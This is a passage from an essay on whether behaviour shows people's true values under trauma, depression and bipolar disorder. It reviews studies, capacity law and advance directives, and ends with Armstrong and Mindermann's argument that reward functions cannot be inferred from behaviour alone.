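The weight η sets how strongly a surprise affects attention. Suppose κ has settled at 0.2 for two people, and then each has a surprise of size 1. κ rises to 0.28 for the first person, whose η is 0.1, and to 0.68 for the second, whose η is 0.6. If the next surprise is the same size for both, the second person will change their expectation more than twice as much as the first.

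In *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2018) measured both effects in 68 American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, 39 of whom had PTSD. The veterans repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which usually cost them less money than the other. The weight η was higher in veterans with PTSD by roughly one standard deviation, a large difference, while α was about the same in both groups. Veterans with PTSD also had a higher η than 20 people who had depression without PTSD. Veterans with and without PTSD chose the better symbol equally often, although the task ran until people had learned.

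These results fit the view that trauma changes learning but not values. But someone who learns more from surprises should also learn more from a surprisingly safe street, so a high η doesn't explain why fear lasts. Brown and colleagues suggest that κ may fall further once outcomes become predictable, so that people stop learning before they have fully learned that they are safe. They don't settle when a higher η helps and when it harms. By contrast, an earlier study, *Learning to Obtain Reward, but Not Avoid Punishment* (Myers, Moustafa and colleagues, 2013), found that PTSD symptoms in male veterans affected learning about rewards but not learning to avoid punishments.

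The soldier's trouble with bins may instead come from how he groups his experiences. If he thinks of the bins abroad and the bins at home as different things, a safe year at home teaches him that bins here are harmless. If he groups them together, he learns that bins are sometimes deadly, and he can never be sure that one is safe. Norbury, Brinkman and colleagues (2021), in *Latent cause inference during extinction learning in trauma-exposed individuals*, tested this idea on 56 people with varying levels of post-traumatic stress. Each person learned that a signal was dangerous and then saw it become safe. People with more severe PTSD were more likely to treat the dangerous and safe periods as having one underlying cause.

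Animal research suggests that the opposite habit can preserve fear too. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, researchers taught animals that a tone meant a shock. When the shocks stopped abruptly, the fear faded but later came back. When the shocks gradually became rarer, the fear did not return. The proposed explanation is that the animal treats a sudden change as a new situation, so it learns that the new situation is safe and keeps its old memory of danger. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies the same reasoning to patients who relapse after exposure therapy. A value model that had to correct a person's beliefs would need to identify which of these mistakes the person was making, and the evidence doesn't yet show which it is.

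Trauma may not have caused all of these differences. *A prospective study of pre-trauma fear learning and extinction as risk factors* (Acheson, Howlett and colleagues, 2025) tested American servicemen shortly before they went to Afghanistan. The men learned that one coloured shape often came before a puff of air to the throat and that another never did. Of the 643 men in the final analysis, 32 developed at least partial PTSD after coming home. Before they left, these 32 men's startle reactions had differed less between the two shapes than the other men's had. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation between men, but the later combat can't have caused it. Experience in Afghanistan may have taught these men to expect danger, but they already had more difficulty telling danger from safety before they went.

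### Exploring less after childhood adversity

Children who grow up with abuse, neglect or chaos have years to learn what to expect from other people and new situations. They may therefore explore less as adults, since trying something new makes sense only if it might turn out better. *Individuals with adverse childhood experiences explore less and underweight reward feedback* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2022) tested this with a computer game about picking apples. Players could stay with a tree whose crop was shrinking or move to a new one. The 47 of 145 adults who reported four or more adverse childhood experiences moved on less often and collected fewer apples than the others.

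The finding is less certain than it first looked. Clearer Thinking's *Report #13* describes a replication attempt in which the effect went in the same direction but was not statistically significant. However, studies of other samples have found similar results. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* (2023) links unstable homes and unpredictable care to less exploration, after allowing for anxiety and stress. *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement* reports less exploration among poorer adolescents in a sample of 124, though poverty is not the same as trauma.

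Research on how adversity affects learning about rewards is even more divided. In a systematic review, *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin*, 14 of 28 studies found weaker responses to reward after childhood adversity, and most of the rest had null results. *Ventral striatal activity links adversity and reward processing in children* found that children who had faced more adversity learned better from rewards (a correlation of 0.55 in about 40 children). *Impact of Early Life Stress on Reward Circuit Function and Regulation* reports that good foster care begun between 6 and 33 months of age repaired reward learning in children raised in institutions, so at least some of the damage depends on a child's surroundings.

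Even a reliable drop in exploration would not show whether values or expectations had changed. An adult who stays with the old tree may expect the new one to be worse, which is a belief that more experience could correct, or may dislike not knowing, which is a preference.

### Expectations that fit dangerous surroundings

Willem Frankenhuis and other researchers who study development from an evolutionary perspective object to describing all of this as damage. They argue that a child in a harsh home adapts to that home. In *Early adversity and the development of explore-exploit tradeoffs*, Frankenhuis and Alison Gopnik propose that early experience sets the balance between exploring and using what one already knows. Mistakes are more harmful to a child who can't count on adults for protection, so it makes sense for that child to stop experimenting sooner. Seth Pollak and Pawan Sinha (2002)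 found that physically abused children could recognise an angry face from less visual information than other children needed, a skill that fits this account.

Frequent false alarms can also be sensible. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares anxiety to a smoke detector, which people would rather have go off too easily than too late. If an attack does 100 units of harm and running away does 1, a person should run whenever the chance of attack is above 1%. They would be right to run even if 98 of every 100 alarms were false, though an observer who saw only those 98 might well call them paranoid.

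The same habits can become harmful when life changes. *Childhood maltreatment is associated with lower exploration and disrupted prefrontal activity* found that maltreated children explored less when rewards kept changing. Exploring less seemed to protect them against later symptoms such as anxiety and depression, but it may have long-term drawbacks. Huys, Daw and Dayan (2015), in *Depression*, similarly argue that the symptoms of low mood are probably useful in hard times and become a disorder when they start to reinforce themselves.

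Researchers can use this account to explain opposite results. Lloyd and colleagues predicted that adults with difficult childhoods would rely heavily on the latest result, because information soon goes out of date in an unstable world. They found instead that these adults gave feedback too little weight. *Structural stressors, neurocognition in reward-related decision making and substance use risk* interprets this as adaptive too, on the grounds that long-term trends may be the better guide when life is volatile. Both arguments are plausible, but if either result would have counted as an adaptation, neither is strong evidence for one. A fair test would measure how a child's surroundings changed and work out the best strategy for those surroundings before looking at what the child does.

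### When the danger is still there

The case for correcting beliefs depends on those beliefs being false. A woman who has left a violent partner may change her route to work, keep her curtains closed and refuse to give out her address. If he is still looking for her, she is right to do all three. A system that lowered her fear to match the average risk in her town would put her in danger, because the average includes thousands of people whom nobody is looking for.

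Whole communities can be in this position. Gary Diamond and colleagues (2010) argued that some people in Sderot, an Israeli town under repeated rocket fire, were responding to continuing danger rather than suffering from a disorder that persists after danger has passed. Unpleasant surroundings can also directly affect learning in people with no history of trauma. In *Reward and avoidance learning in the context of aversive environments* (Sebold, Garbusow and colleagues, 2019), 54 healthy young men played a version of the two-step task with pictures in the background. When the pictures were unpleasant, the men's habit-like learning became stronger for avoiding losses and weaker for winning rewards.

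An observer therefore needs good information about the person's circumstances before changing any of their beliefs. In the street example, correcting the woman's estimate is right if one walk in 1,000 ends in a robbery, but reckless if one in ten does. Her avoidance is the same in both cases. Someone who lives with a danger often knows more about it than the observer does, although avoiding it stops them from keeping that knowledge up to date.

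### Fear that isn't a belief

Some symptoms of PTSD are not expectations. During a flashback, a survivor may see and hear an attack as if it were happening again, while knowing that it happened years ago. In dissociation, people feel detached from their bodies or the world seems unreal. Dan Stein and colleagues (2013) found these dissociative symptoms in 14% of people with PTSD in surveys across 16 countries. Someone who goes numb during an argument and agrees to everything isn't acting on a mistaken forecast. They may have no real choice at that moment, as with the lost abilities that even Caplan counts as constraints.

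Flashbacks can also make avoidance more reasonable than it looks. If the smell of smoke reliably brings back a fire, a survivor who avoids barbecues is right to expect that they will hurt, as chopping vegetables hurts the man with arthritis, so there is no false belief to correct. Beliefs still play some part. *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* tested survivors of the 2015 Paris attacks while they tried to suppress memories. Those with PTSD relied too much on predicting when a memory would intrude, and they coped badly when one intruded anyway. This pattern was stronger in people with more severe avoidance.

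Fear can differ from stated belief. In the study by Acheson and colleagues, the men who later developed PTSD said as accurately as the others which shape would bring the puff of air, but their startle reactions did not distinguish between the two shapes. *Predicting Fear Extinction in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that among adults with PTSD symptoms, those who startled more in the dark, which the experiment had not taught them to fear, were slower to lose a fear they had just learned. Telling such people the true odds might change nothing, because they already know them. Their reactions fit Sripada's account of urges better than a theory of mistaken beliefs.

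### When trauma changes what people care about

Many survivors say that trauma changed their values, and some are glad of it. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun named this post-traumatic growth. Their 1996 questionnaire on it asks, for instance, whether people have become closer to others, found new possibilities or changed their priorities. A man who leaves a career in banking after a car crash to spend more time with his children may now care about different things, rather than overestimate the risk of crashes.

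However, people may not be reliable judges of how much they have changed. Patricia Frazier and colleagues (2009) questioned students before and after a period in which 122 of them went through a traumatic event. The growth these students reported was only weakly related to the change between their earlier and later answers. Believing that good came of a trauma may be a way of coping with it. But even a mistaken belief that one has changed can matter if one goes on to live by it.

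Brain scans don't easily separate changed values from changed expectations. *Differential Associations of Childhood Abuse and Neglect with Neural Responses* found that adults who had suffered more abuse as children showed a weaker response to social rewards in the striatum, a region involved in motivation. The paper offers two explanations. People who were hurt when they expected affection may take kindness as a sign of danger, or they may have come to find company less rewarding. The first would be a change in expectation and the second a change in value.

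Experiments with money give some evidence that violence can change preferences. Maarten Voors and colleagues (2012) found that people in Burundi who had experienced more violence during its civil war gave more to their neighbours and took more risks. In Afghanistan, Michael Callen and colleagues (2014) asked more than 1,000 civilians to choose between gambles and sure payments, after prompting some of them to recall a frightening experience. Those who had been prompted and lived where there had been attacks preferred certainty more strongly. The studies measured different things, so they don't strictly conflict, but neither suggests that violence has one simple effect on how people feel about risk.

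The Afghan result counts against the view that trauma changes only expectations. The researchers told people the odds of each gamble, so a false belief about danger can't easily explain why they wanted a sure payment, unless fear made them distrust the researchers. A model that corrected only a person's estimate of danger would miss this change. The result counts equally against calling the preference a lasting value, because exposure to violence and a few minutes of remembering had produced it together. If the researchers hadn't asked people to remember, a model that treated the preference as part of their values could have reached a different answer.

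## The view that the person's judgement when well should decide

The Afghan civilians who had lived through attacks chose differently when researchers asked them to recall a frightening experience before choosing. On the fifth view, their values are determined by the considered judgement they reach when informed and fit to decide, not by either set of choices. Illness matters when it stops a person from reaching that judgement or acting on it.

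This view is about whose judgement decides, so it can agree with any of the other four in a particular case. Once well, the person who accepted four invitations out of ten might say that dread had kept them at home and that they had always wanted to go. They might equally say that the quiet months did them good and that they have no wish to see those friends again, and the refusals are consistent with either answer.

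### Forms of reflective endorsement

The economist John Harsanyi (1977) separated the preferences people show in their behaviour from what he called their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, if the street is in fact safe, the woman who walks home by the river each evening truly prefers the short cut. The last condition is hard to apply, because a man with depression may have his facts right and reason carefully, and someone still has to judge whether his state of mind is suitable.

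The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) looked instead at what people want to want. He described three drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, another is glad to have his, and the third has no view about which of his desires he should act on. All three take the drug, so an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell them apart. The first man's craving, which he has but does not want to act on, is close to what Alexander means by an urge.

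Critics asked why a desire about a desire should have special authority, since a person could have a further desire about that one. Frankfurt answered that people sometimes identify with a desire so decisively that further questions stop mattering to them. But illness can also make a person identify decisively with a desire, as the dispute over anorexia shows, so his account needs something like Harsanyi's condition on the person's state of mind.

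Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a third form of this view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for a very powerful AI. He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky would have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He also warned that small differences in how the AI extrapolates may lead to very different wishes, and that the improved Fred may want something the present Fred would find incomprehensible. Both problems are worse if the AI starts from someone who is severely depressed, because thinking faster about a hopeless future won't necessarily cure the hopelessness.

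A person can report today whether they endorse a desire, in Frankfurt's sense, whereas Harsanyi and Yudkowsky describe a judgement that nobody has actually made. Someone who has recovered from an episode of illness is a useful middle case, because they can look back on it and give an opinion.

### Decision-making capacity in law

Courts and doctors can't wait for a person's ideal judgement, so they ask whether the person's present ability to decide meets a threshold. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if a problem with their mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and doctors may not conclude that someone lacks it merely because they think the person's choice is unwise. When someone does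 lack capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider their past and present wishes, beliefs and values.

Capacity is therefore a weaker standard than considered judgement. If a man understands what an operation involves and refuses it on a whim, the law respects his decision, even though he might change his mind after a night's sleep. The capacity test determines who gets to decide, without assessing whether the decision reflects what the person values.

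Most psychiatric patients may well have the capacity to make medical decisions. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* puts the share at up to three-quarters, though the underlying studies' methods differed too much to give a precise figure. Capacity is hard to assess in depressed patients because depression tends to spare their grasp of medical facts while weakening their sense of why those facts matter to them. Sullivan and Youngner (1994) argue that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding that someone's medical decisions are impaired. They think doctors may sometimes honour a patient's wish to die, after treating the depression as well as they can and finding the patient competent.

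Mental health law often uses a different test. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Why have I not been told about this?* that compulsory treatment under the Mental Health Act 1983 depends on the risk of harm to the patient or others, and that doctors could use the Act to overrule a refusal of treatment that the patient had made in advance with full capacity. Doctors could not overrule the advance refusals of people with a physical illness in this way.

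After Norway moved to a capacity-based law in September 2017, some patients came off compulsory community treatment because assessors judged them able to consent. *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* describes interviews with 12 people who had been under such treatment orders. More than two years after the orders ended, almost all were receiving the same care as before. They may have come to want it, and several felt more respected. But some said that years of coercion had left them passive, and passive patients may keep accepting injections without endorsing them.

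### Binding oneself in advance

This view suits bipolar disorder unusually well. People have episodes of mania or depression with periods of good health in between, so they can plan for an illness they already know. Some write a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

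*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) is the first case report of someone using one. "Jessica", a mother of two in her fifties, had been in hospital four times and feared that another episode would make her lose the job she was about to start. She knew that when manic she stopped taking olanzapine, which calms her but makes her gain weight, because she then cares more about staying slim than staying calm. With a psychiatrist, she wrote down how she behaves when she can no longer decide about treatment. When manic she is agitated, talkative and uninhibited, and when depressed she is passive and hardly speaks.

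Her directive was not legally binding in England and could only inform the doctors who decided whether to detain her. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that her experience supports self-binding as a way to increase autonomy. But they chose her partly because she relapsed during the study and wanted to publicise such directives, and one willing volunteer's experience can't show how often they work.

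Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea. Hindley and colleagues surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK and received usable answers from 932 people with the diagnosis. Of these, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that 719 of the 932 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea and 90 (10%) did not. They analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Among the 463 supporters in that group, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that she wanted to die when she was depressed but not when she was well.

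These figures probably overstate support. Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or its companion for carers, and they may have been keener on planning than the rest. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also described a plan that doctors would respect "even if they no longer agree with it", without mentioning compulsory treatment, so someone who wanted doctors to honour an advance refusal of medication could have said yes. Still, many supporters knew from experience what detention involves. About 36% of those who gave reasons had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

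### Patients' later views of involuntary treatment

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment. He thought overruling a patient is justified if they cannot decide for themselves and would be grateful later. Researchers have since asked patients who were treated against their will whether they are grateful.

A team at the Maudsley Hospital in London tried to identify the patients whose opinions should count most under this view. They interviewed 200 people soon after admission and found that 115 lacked capacity to decide about their main treatment. They saw 94 of those 115 again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of the 35 (83%) said that doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 who still lacked capacity and could answer the question, 20 (41%) said the same.

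The 83% figure is weaker support for treating people first and asking them afterwards than it first appears, because the test of capacity is not fully independent of the answer. Assessors look partly at appreciation, which means accepting that the facts about an illness and its treatment apply to oneself. A patient who still denied being ill could fail on that point and so be excluded from the group in which 83% agreed. Among everyone who answered, whether or not they had regained capacity, agreement falls to 49 out of 84, or 58%.

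Larger studies found less agreement than the Maudsley team did. Researchers followed people admitted against their will to 22 English hospitals, and asked them a year later to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Only 40% gave a rating above 5. In a linked study, some of the same researchers recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After one month 55% thought the admission had been right, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. Nobody tested capacity at follow-up in either study, so some of those who disagreed may still have been too ill to decide.

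The approval rate at one year is uncertain because many patients dropped out. *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients* reports that the English researchers interviewed 778 of 1,570 eligible patients within a week of admission, and reached 546 of them at one month, 473 at three months and 396 at one year. About 158 people approved at one year. The true figure among the 778 would be 20% if everyone who dropped out disapproved and 69% if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but people who resented their treatment had an obvious reason to avoid another interview about it.

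Pressure could also inflate approval. A patient on a ward may think that agreeing with the doctors will get them discharged sooner. The Maudsley interviewers told patients that the interviews were independent of the ward and would not affect their care, but some patients may not have believed this. Gratitude is harder to interpret, because someone who is relieved to feel better may approve of everything that led up to it, including unnecessary force. Other pressures could reduce approval, since a person who spent weeks insisting that they were not ill may find it humiliating to change their mind.

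How staff treat people seems to matter too. In the English study, each extra point of satisfaction with treatment in the first week (on a scale from 0 to 10) raised the odds of later approval by 27%, while diagnosis and the severity of symptoms did not predict it. Differences in diagnosis and symptoms also did not explain the gap between countries. So a patient's later view is partly a judgement of the hospital, and we can't treat it simply as the person correcting, once well, what they thought when ill.

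### Life-sustaining care before and after depression

Depression allows a more direct test because researchers can ask people the same question before and after treatment. If low mood hides a wish to live, recovered patients should want more life-sustaining care than they did when depressed.

Lee and Ganzini (1994), in *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, asked 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed hospital patients over 65 about their preferences for such therapy in their present state and in four imagined illnesses. Within six months they re-interviewed 34 of the depressed patients and 40 of the others. Preferences did not change significantly, even in those who had recovered, but the depressed patients' answers were less stable than the comparison group's, except on resuscitation.

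Ganzini and colleagues then studied patients on a psychiatric ward in *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences* (1994). Of the 43 people who completed interviews at admission and discharge, 24 were in remission by the end. Most did not want more treatment than before, but 11 (26%) wanted clearly more. These 11 had started out more severely depressed, more hopeless, and more inclined to overestimate the risks of treatment and underestimate its benefits. That pattern fits a change in expectations at least as well as a change in how much they valued being alive.

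An Australian team found a larger effect. Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, asked 22 older patients which of seven treatments, such as kidney dialysis and a ventilator, they would accept in a sudden illness with a good chance of recovery, and which they would accept if the chance was uncertain. Among the 18 patients who became less depressed, the average number of acceptances rose from 6.4 to 9.6 out of a possible 14. Most of the rise came from the illness with a good outlook, where the average went from 4.0 to 6.1 out of seven. The rise for the uncertain illness, from 2.3 to 3.4, was not statistically significant.

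Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Ganzini and colleagues counted only an increase of three or more treatments out of 14, so a patient who went from six to eight counted as unchanged. They also waited 24.5 days on average, against 88.5 in the Australian study, and wishes may recover more slowly than mood. Their patients were four-fifths men, and Hooper's were four-fifths women. Hooper and colleagues had no comparison group, so part of the rise could have happened without any treatment.

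It isn't even clear that depressed people generally want less care. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, Garrett and colleagues studied more than 2,500 chronically ill people over 65 and found that those who were depressed wanted more treatment than the others. So waiting for recovery would seldom change a patient's choice in mild depression, but quite often would in severe depression. Hooper and colleagues recommend that doctors try to treat severe depression before acting on a refusal of care, unless the patient made their wishes known before falling ill. The two teams disagree about moderate depression, and their samples are too small to settle the question.

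### Economic choices after therapy

Answers to hypothetical questions about ventilators may not show what people do with their own time and money. Trials in Ghana and India come closer to measuring that, and because the researchers assigned treatment at random, they can separate its effects from recovery that would have happened anyway.

In rural Ghana, Nathan Barker and colleagues (2022) tested a 12-week course of group therapy in a trial with 7,227 people from poor households who had not been selected for depression. One to three months after the course, those offered therapy had better mental health, did better on measures of thinking and social skills, and took a more favourable view of their own economic position. They benefited whether or not they had been distressed at the start. A person who chooses differently after therapy therefore hasn't necessarily recovered from an illness,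 because they may never have been ill.

Two teams in India did study people with depression. Manuela Angelucci and Daniel Bennett (2024) gave 1,000 depressed adults in Karnataka antidepressant treatment, help with earning a living, both or neither. The combination reduced depression for longer than the drugs alone, yet treating depression did not significantly raise earnings, spending or investment in children. Bhat and colleagues (2022) followed up 775 people four to five years after two trials of brief psychotherapy. Those who had received it were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed. They described themselves as more patient and generous and were less overconfident about a new kind of work, but they were no more likely to have a job.

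Most of the people Bhat and colleagues traced were women with few chances of paid work, so they may have wanted jobs and found none. These results therefore don't rule out that recovery released a hidden wish to work. The change in how they saw themselves would not show up in their earnings. It did show up in what they said, but that alone can't establish whether therapy made them more patient or taught them to describe themselves that way.

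### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) reject the search for true preferences, which they call preference purification. They think many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist identifies the errors the shell introduces, removes them, and treats what is left as what the person really wants. An example is Bernheim and Rangel's model, in which people choose sensibly in a cold state but make mistakes in a hot one.

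Infante and colleagues object that psychologists have found no such inner agent. A customer might pick cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even if he reasoned perfectly, the sight of the cake might still make him want it more. That wouldn't be a mistake of logic, and there may be no fact about which dessert he would prefer regardless of where they are placed. Correcting his errors therefore need not produce a single consistent set of preferences.

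The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can correct people's mistakes without believing that they have a perfectly rational agent inside them. If someone drinks from a glass of petrol thinking it is gin, we can say what they would have chosen had they known. He is right about cases like this, but they involve a plain error of fact. Infante and colleagues' objection is strongest where the facts are clear but the person's feelings vary, which is true of much mental illness.

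A defender of considered judgement has a better answer, which is to drop the idea that the judgement existed all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. Jessica formed her preference about olanzapine by thinking about several episodes and talking to a psychiatrist. Her decision can have authority because of how she reached it. But it may also depend on who asked her and how, so two careful interviews could produce different considered judgements.

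Sugden's alternative is to give people as many opportunities as possible to act on whatever they want at the time, and to stop asking which wants are genuine. This respects the cake-eater, but it is less useful to someone who expects to spend her savings during her next manic episode and asks her family to take away her bank card. She wants fewer opportunities, and always favouring more would mean overriding her request when she is trying to prevent harm.

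### Why the well self should outrank the ill one

Some people with bipolar disorder deny that their judgement when well should bind them when they are unwell. Of the 65 respondents in Gergel and colleagues' sample who opposed self-binding, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One respondent enjoys being manic, feels happy and productive, and makes important life changes during these periods. This person does far more damage when depressed, but expects a psychiatrist to insist on treating the mania anyway. Another wrote that someone who is mad is still human and has the right to make bad decisions. A third feared that controlling relatives would hold them to a commitment for ever.

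Considered judgement is supposed to come from a state the person accepts as fit for deciding. But which state they accept may depend on the state they are in. A manic person may see their well self as timid and dulled by drugs, then see their manic self as reckless once they are well. Asking them in both states therefore doesn't settle which one is fit.

One way to choose between the well self and the ill self is to ask which knows more. Several of the survey's respondents said that when depressed they could see only misery, but when well they could remember both states. That is a good reason to trust the well self about suicide, but a weaker one about mania, because people may remember the unpaid bills better than the joy. Another reason to trust the well self is that it usually has to live with the consequences, such as debts and a lost job. But if someone has been depressed for nine years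 out of ten, this argument favours the depressed self, who will probably live with the consequences for longer.

Philosophers have had the same argument about dementia. Ronald Dworkin (1993) discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy rereading the same pages and eating peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He thought that if she had signed a document years earlier refusing all treatment in that state, doctors should follow it, because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that the contented woman has interests of her own, and that her earlier self had no experience of the life she was rejecting. Jessica is in a stronger position than Margo on both counts, because she has been through mania several times and can expect to recover and say whether her plan was a good one.

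The well self doesn't always choose health, either. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his brain. The current allowed him to move, but it made him manic and he lost the capacity to make decisions. When it was off, he was competent but bedridden. Doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. A model that equated considered judgement with a wish to be free of symptoms would have been wrong about what he wanted.

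Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian Kidd (2017) worry more broadly that stereotypes about mental illness lead doctors and others to give the word of psychiatric patients less weight than it deserves. A rule that the well self decides could make this worse by giving staff a standing reason to ignore complaints from anyone who is unwell, including complaints about the staff. The best safeguard is probably to keep the rule narrow. A person might let their well self decide only about medication in mania, so that a manic patient who says a nurse hit him gets the same hearing as anyone else.

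### People who have never been well

Judgement after recovery can't be the standard for someone who has no earlier healthy state to return to. A woman who has had ADHD since childhood has never made a decision without it, and a man who grew up with violence may not remember a time before he expected it. Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, told parents in 1993 that there was no normal child hidden behind the autism, and argued that wishing an autistic person were not autistic means wishing for a different person.

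This is a serious problem for definitions of considered judgement that rely on a past state. The definition used here requires only a state that the person accepts as fit, which may lie in the future. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who had been unhappy for most of her life. On Prozac she became confident and sociable. When she stopped taking it and her old mood began to return, she told him that she was not herself. By her own judgement, her state on Prozac was the one in which she should decide.

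However, Tess made that judgement after the drug had changed her. If another patient had disliked how she felt on the drug and stopped taking it, we would have had to accept her judgement too. Both patients would have been choosing which set of values to keep as well as reporting what they valued. The problem is milder with ADHD medication, since many people take it only on some days and can compare being on and off it within a week. An autistic adult who sees nothing to recover from already accepts the state they are in, so on this view there is no reason to look for another.

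### The UN disability convention and capacity tests

The most far-reaching challenge comes from human rights law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states must stop using tests of mental ability to take decisions away from people. It argued that such tests are discriminatory because assessors apply them mainly to people with disabilities, and that they rest on the assumption that someone can accurately assess the inner workings of another's mind. The committee wants states to support people in making decisions instead of deciding in their best interests. Where nobody can find out what a person wants, it wants states to rely on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Gergel and colleagues note that the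 committee has also called for an end to involuntary treatment.

The committee has good grounds for its first point, since few people have to prove that they can weigh information before making a foolish investment. The evidence on its second point is mixed. Trained assessors who use a structured interview usually agree about who has capacity, so they are not guessing at random, but they could agree because they share a prejudice.

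Gergel and colleagues argue that their respondents challenge the committee's position, because most of them accept that illness impairs their decisions and many want doctors to overrule them when it does. The survey was online and had a low response rate, so its results can't be generalised to all disabled people, and some respondents objected on human rights grounds, as the committee does. But the survey does show that abolishing compulsory treatment would take away something that some patients want.

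Without capacity tests, someone would still have to choose between a person's conflicting wishes. If a man has asked in writing for doctors to keep him in hospital, then demands to leave during a manic episode, whoever interprets his will and preferences has to favour one request over the other. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed treating a person's will as their lasting commitments and their preferences as what they want at the moment, and giving priority to the will when the two conflict. This is the considered-judgement view in the convention's terms, and it faces the same objection from people who value what they want when manic.

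The committee does support advance planning, and says that the person should decide when a directive takes effect and write that into the document. Somebody with bipolar disorder could name a trigger such as three nights without sleep or spending more than £500 in a day. Relatives could check for either without judging the person's state of mind. But a new baby could also keep someone awake for three nights, and replacing a broken boiler could cost more than £500. Moreover, most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents seemed to assume that doctors would act only once the person could no longer decide.

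## Whether behaviour can show which view is right

All five views can account for someone who accepts four invitations out of ten. Watching the person for longer and in more situations isn't enough to show which view is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is true even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Depression researchers have run into a small version of the same problem, and still disagree about whether depressed people care less about rewards or choose more erratically.

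### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

An explanation of someone's behaviour pairs a reward function with a planner. The theorem shows that any reward function can explain the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof is simply to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that person's policy.

Suppose the ten invitations were to four lunches, all of which the person accepted, and six parties, all of which they declined. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations, which they call degenerate, that anyone could construct for this or any other behaviour:

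| Explanation | Value of going to a lunch, and of missing it | Value of going to a party, and of missing it | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Goes to lunches and misses parties, whatever they are worth |
| Flawless | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the option worth most |
| Contrary | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the option worth least |

Under the indifferent explanation, the person cares about nothing and acts mechanically. Under the flawless explanation, they have never made a mistake, which takes Caplan's approach to its limit. Under the contrary explanation, they would love parties and hate lunches, but they always do the opposite of what they want. All three predict the same answer to every future invitation, so seeing more of the person's answers can't show which is right. But an assistant acting on the flawless explanation would decline parties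 on the person's behalf, and one acting on the contrary explanation would accept them.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward makes no difference to which option is best. If an observer can't tell whether a walker likes the river or dislikes the main road, watching a walk that involves only one of them will help. The theorem's ambiguity remains however many situations the observer sees, and it could lead to large losses. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

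### Preferring simple explanations

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. This rule gives little reason to reject the degenerate explanations, even the contrary one, which looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that contains a correct reward function and planner can compute what the person does by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn it into the flawless explanation, which counts an action as 1 if the person takes it and as 0 if not. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

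A realistic explanation may be much longer, because it would have to specify how much the person likes each friend, how strong their dread is and when it strikes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a full account of a person's biases contains a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't supply. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, disputed their argument in 2019, suggesting that a person's real values and planner might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, much as the laws of physics are a short way to generate a long list of observations.

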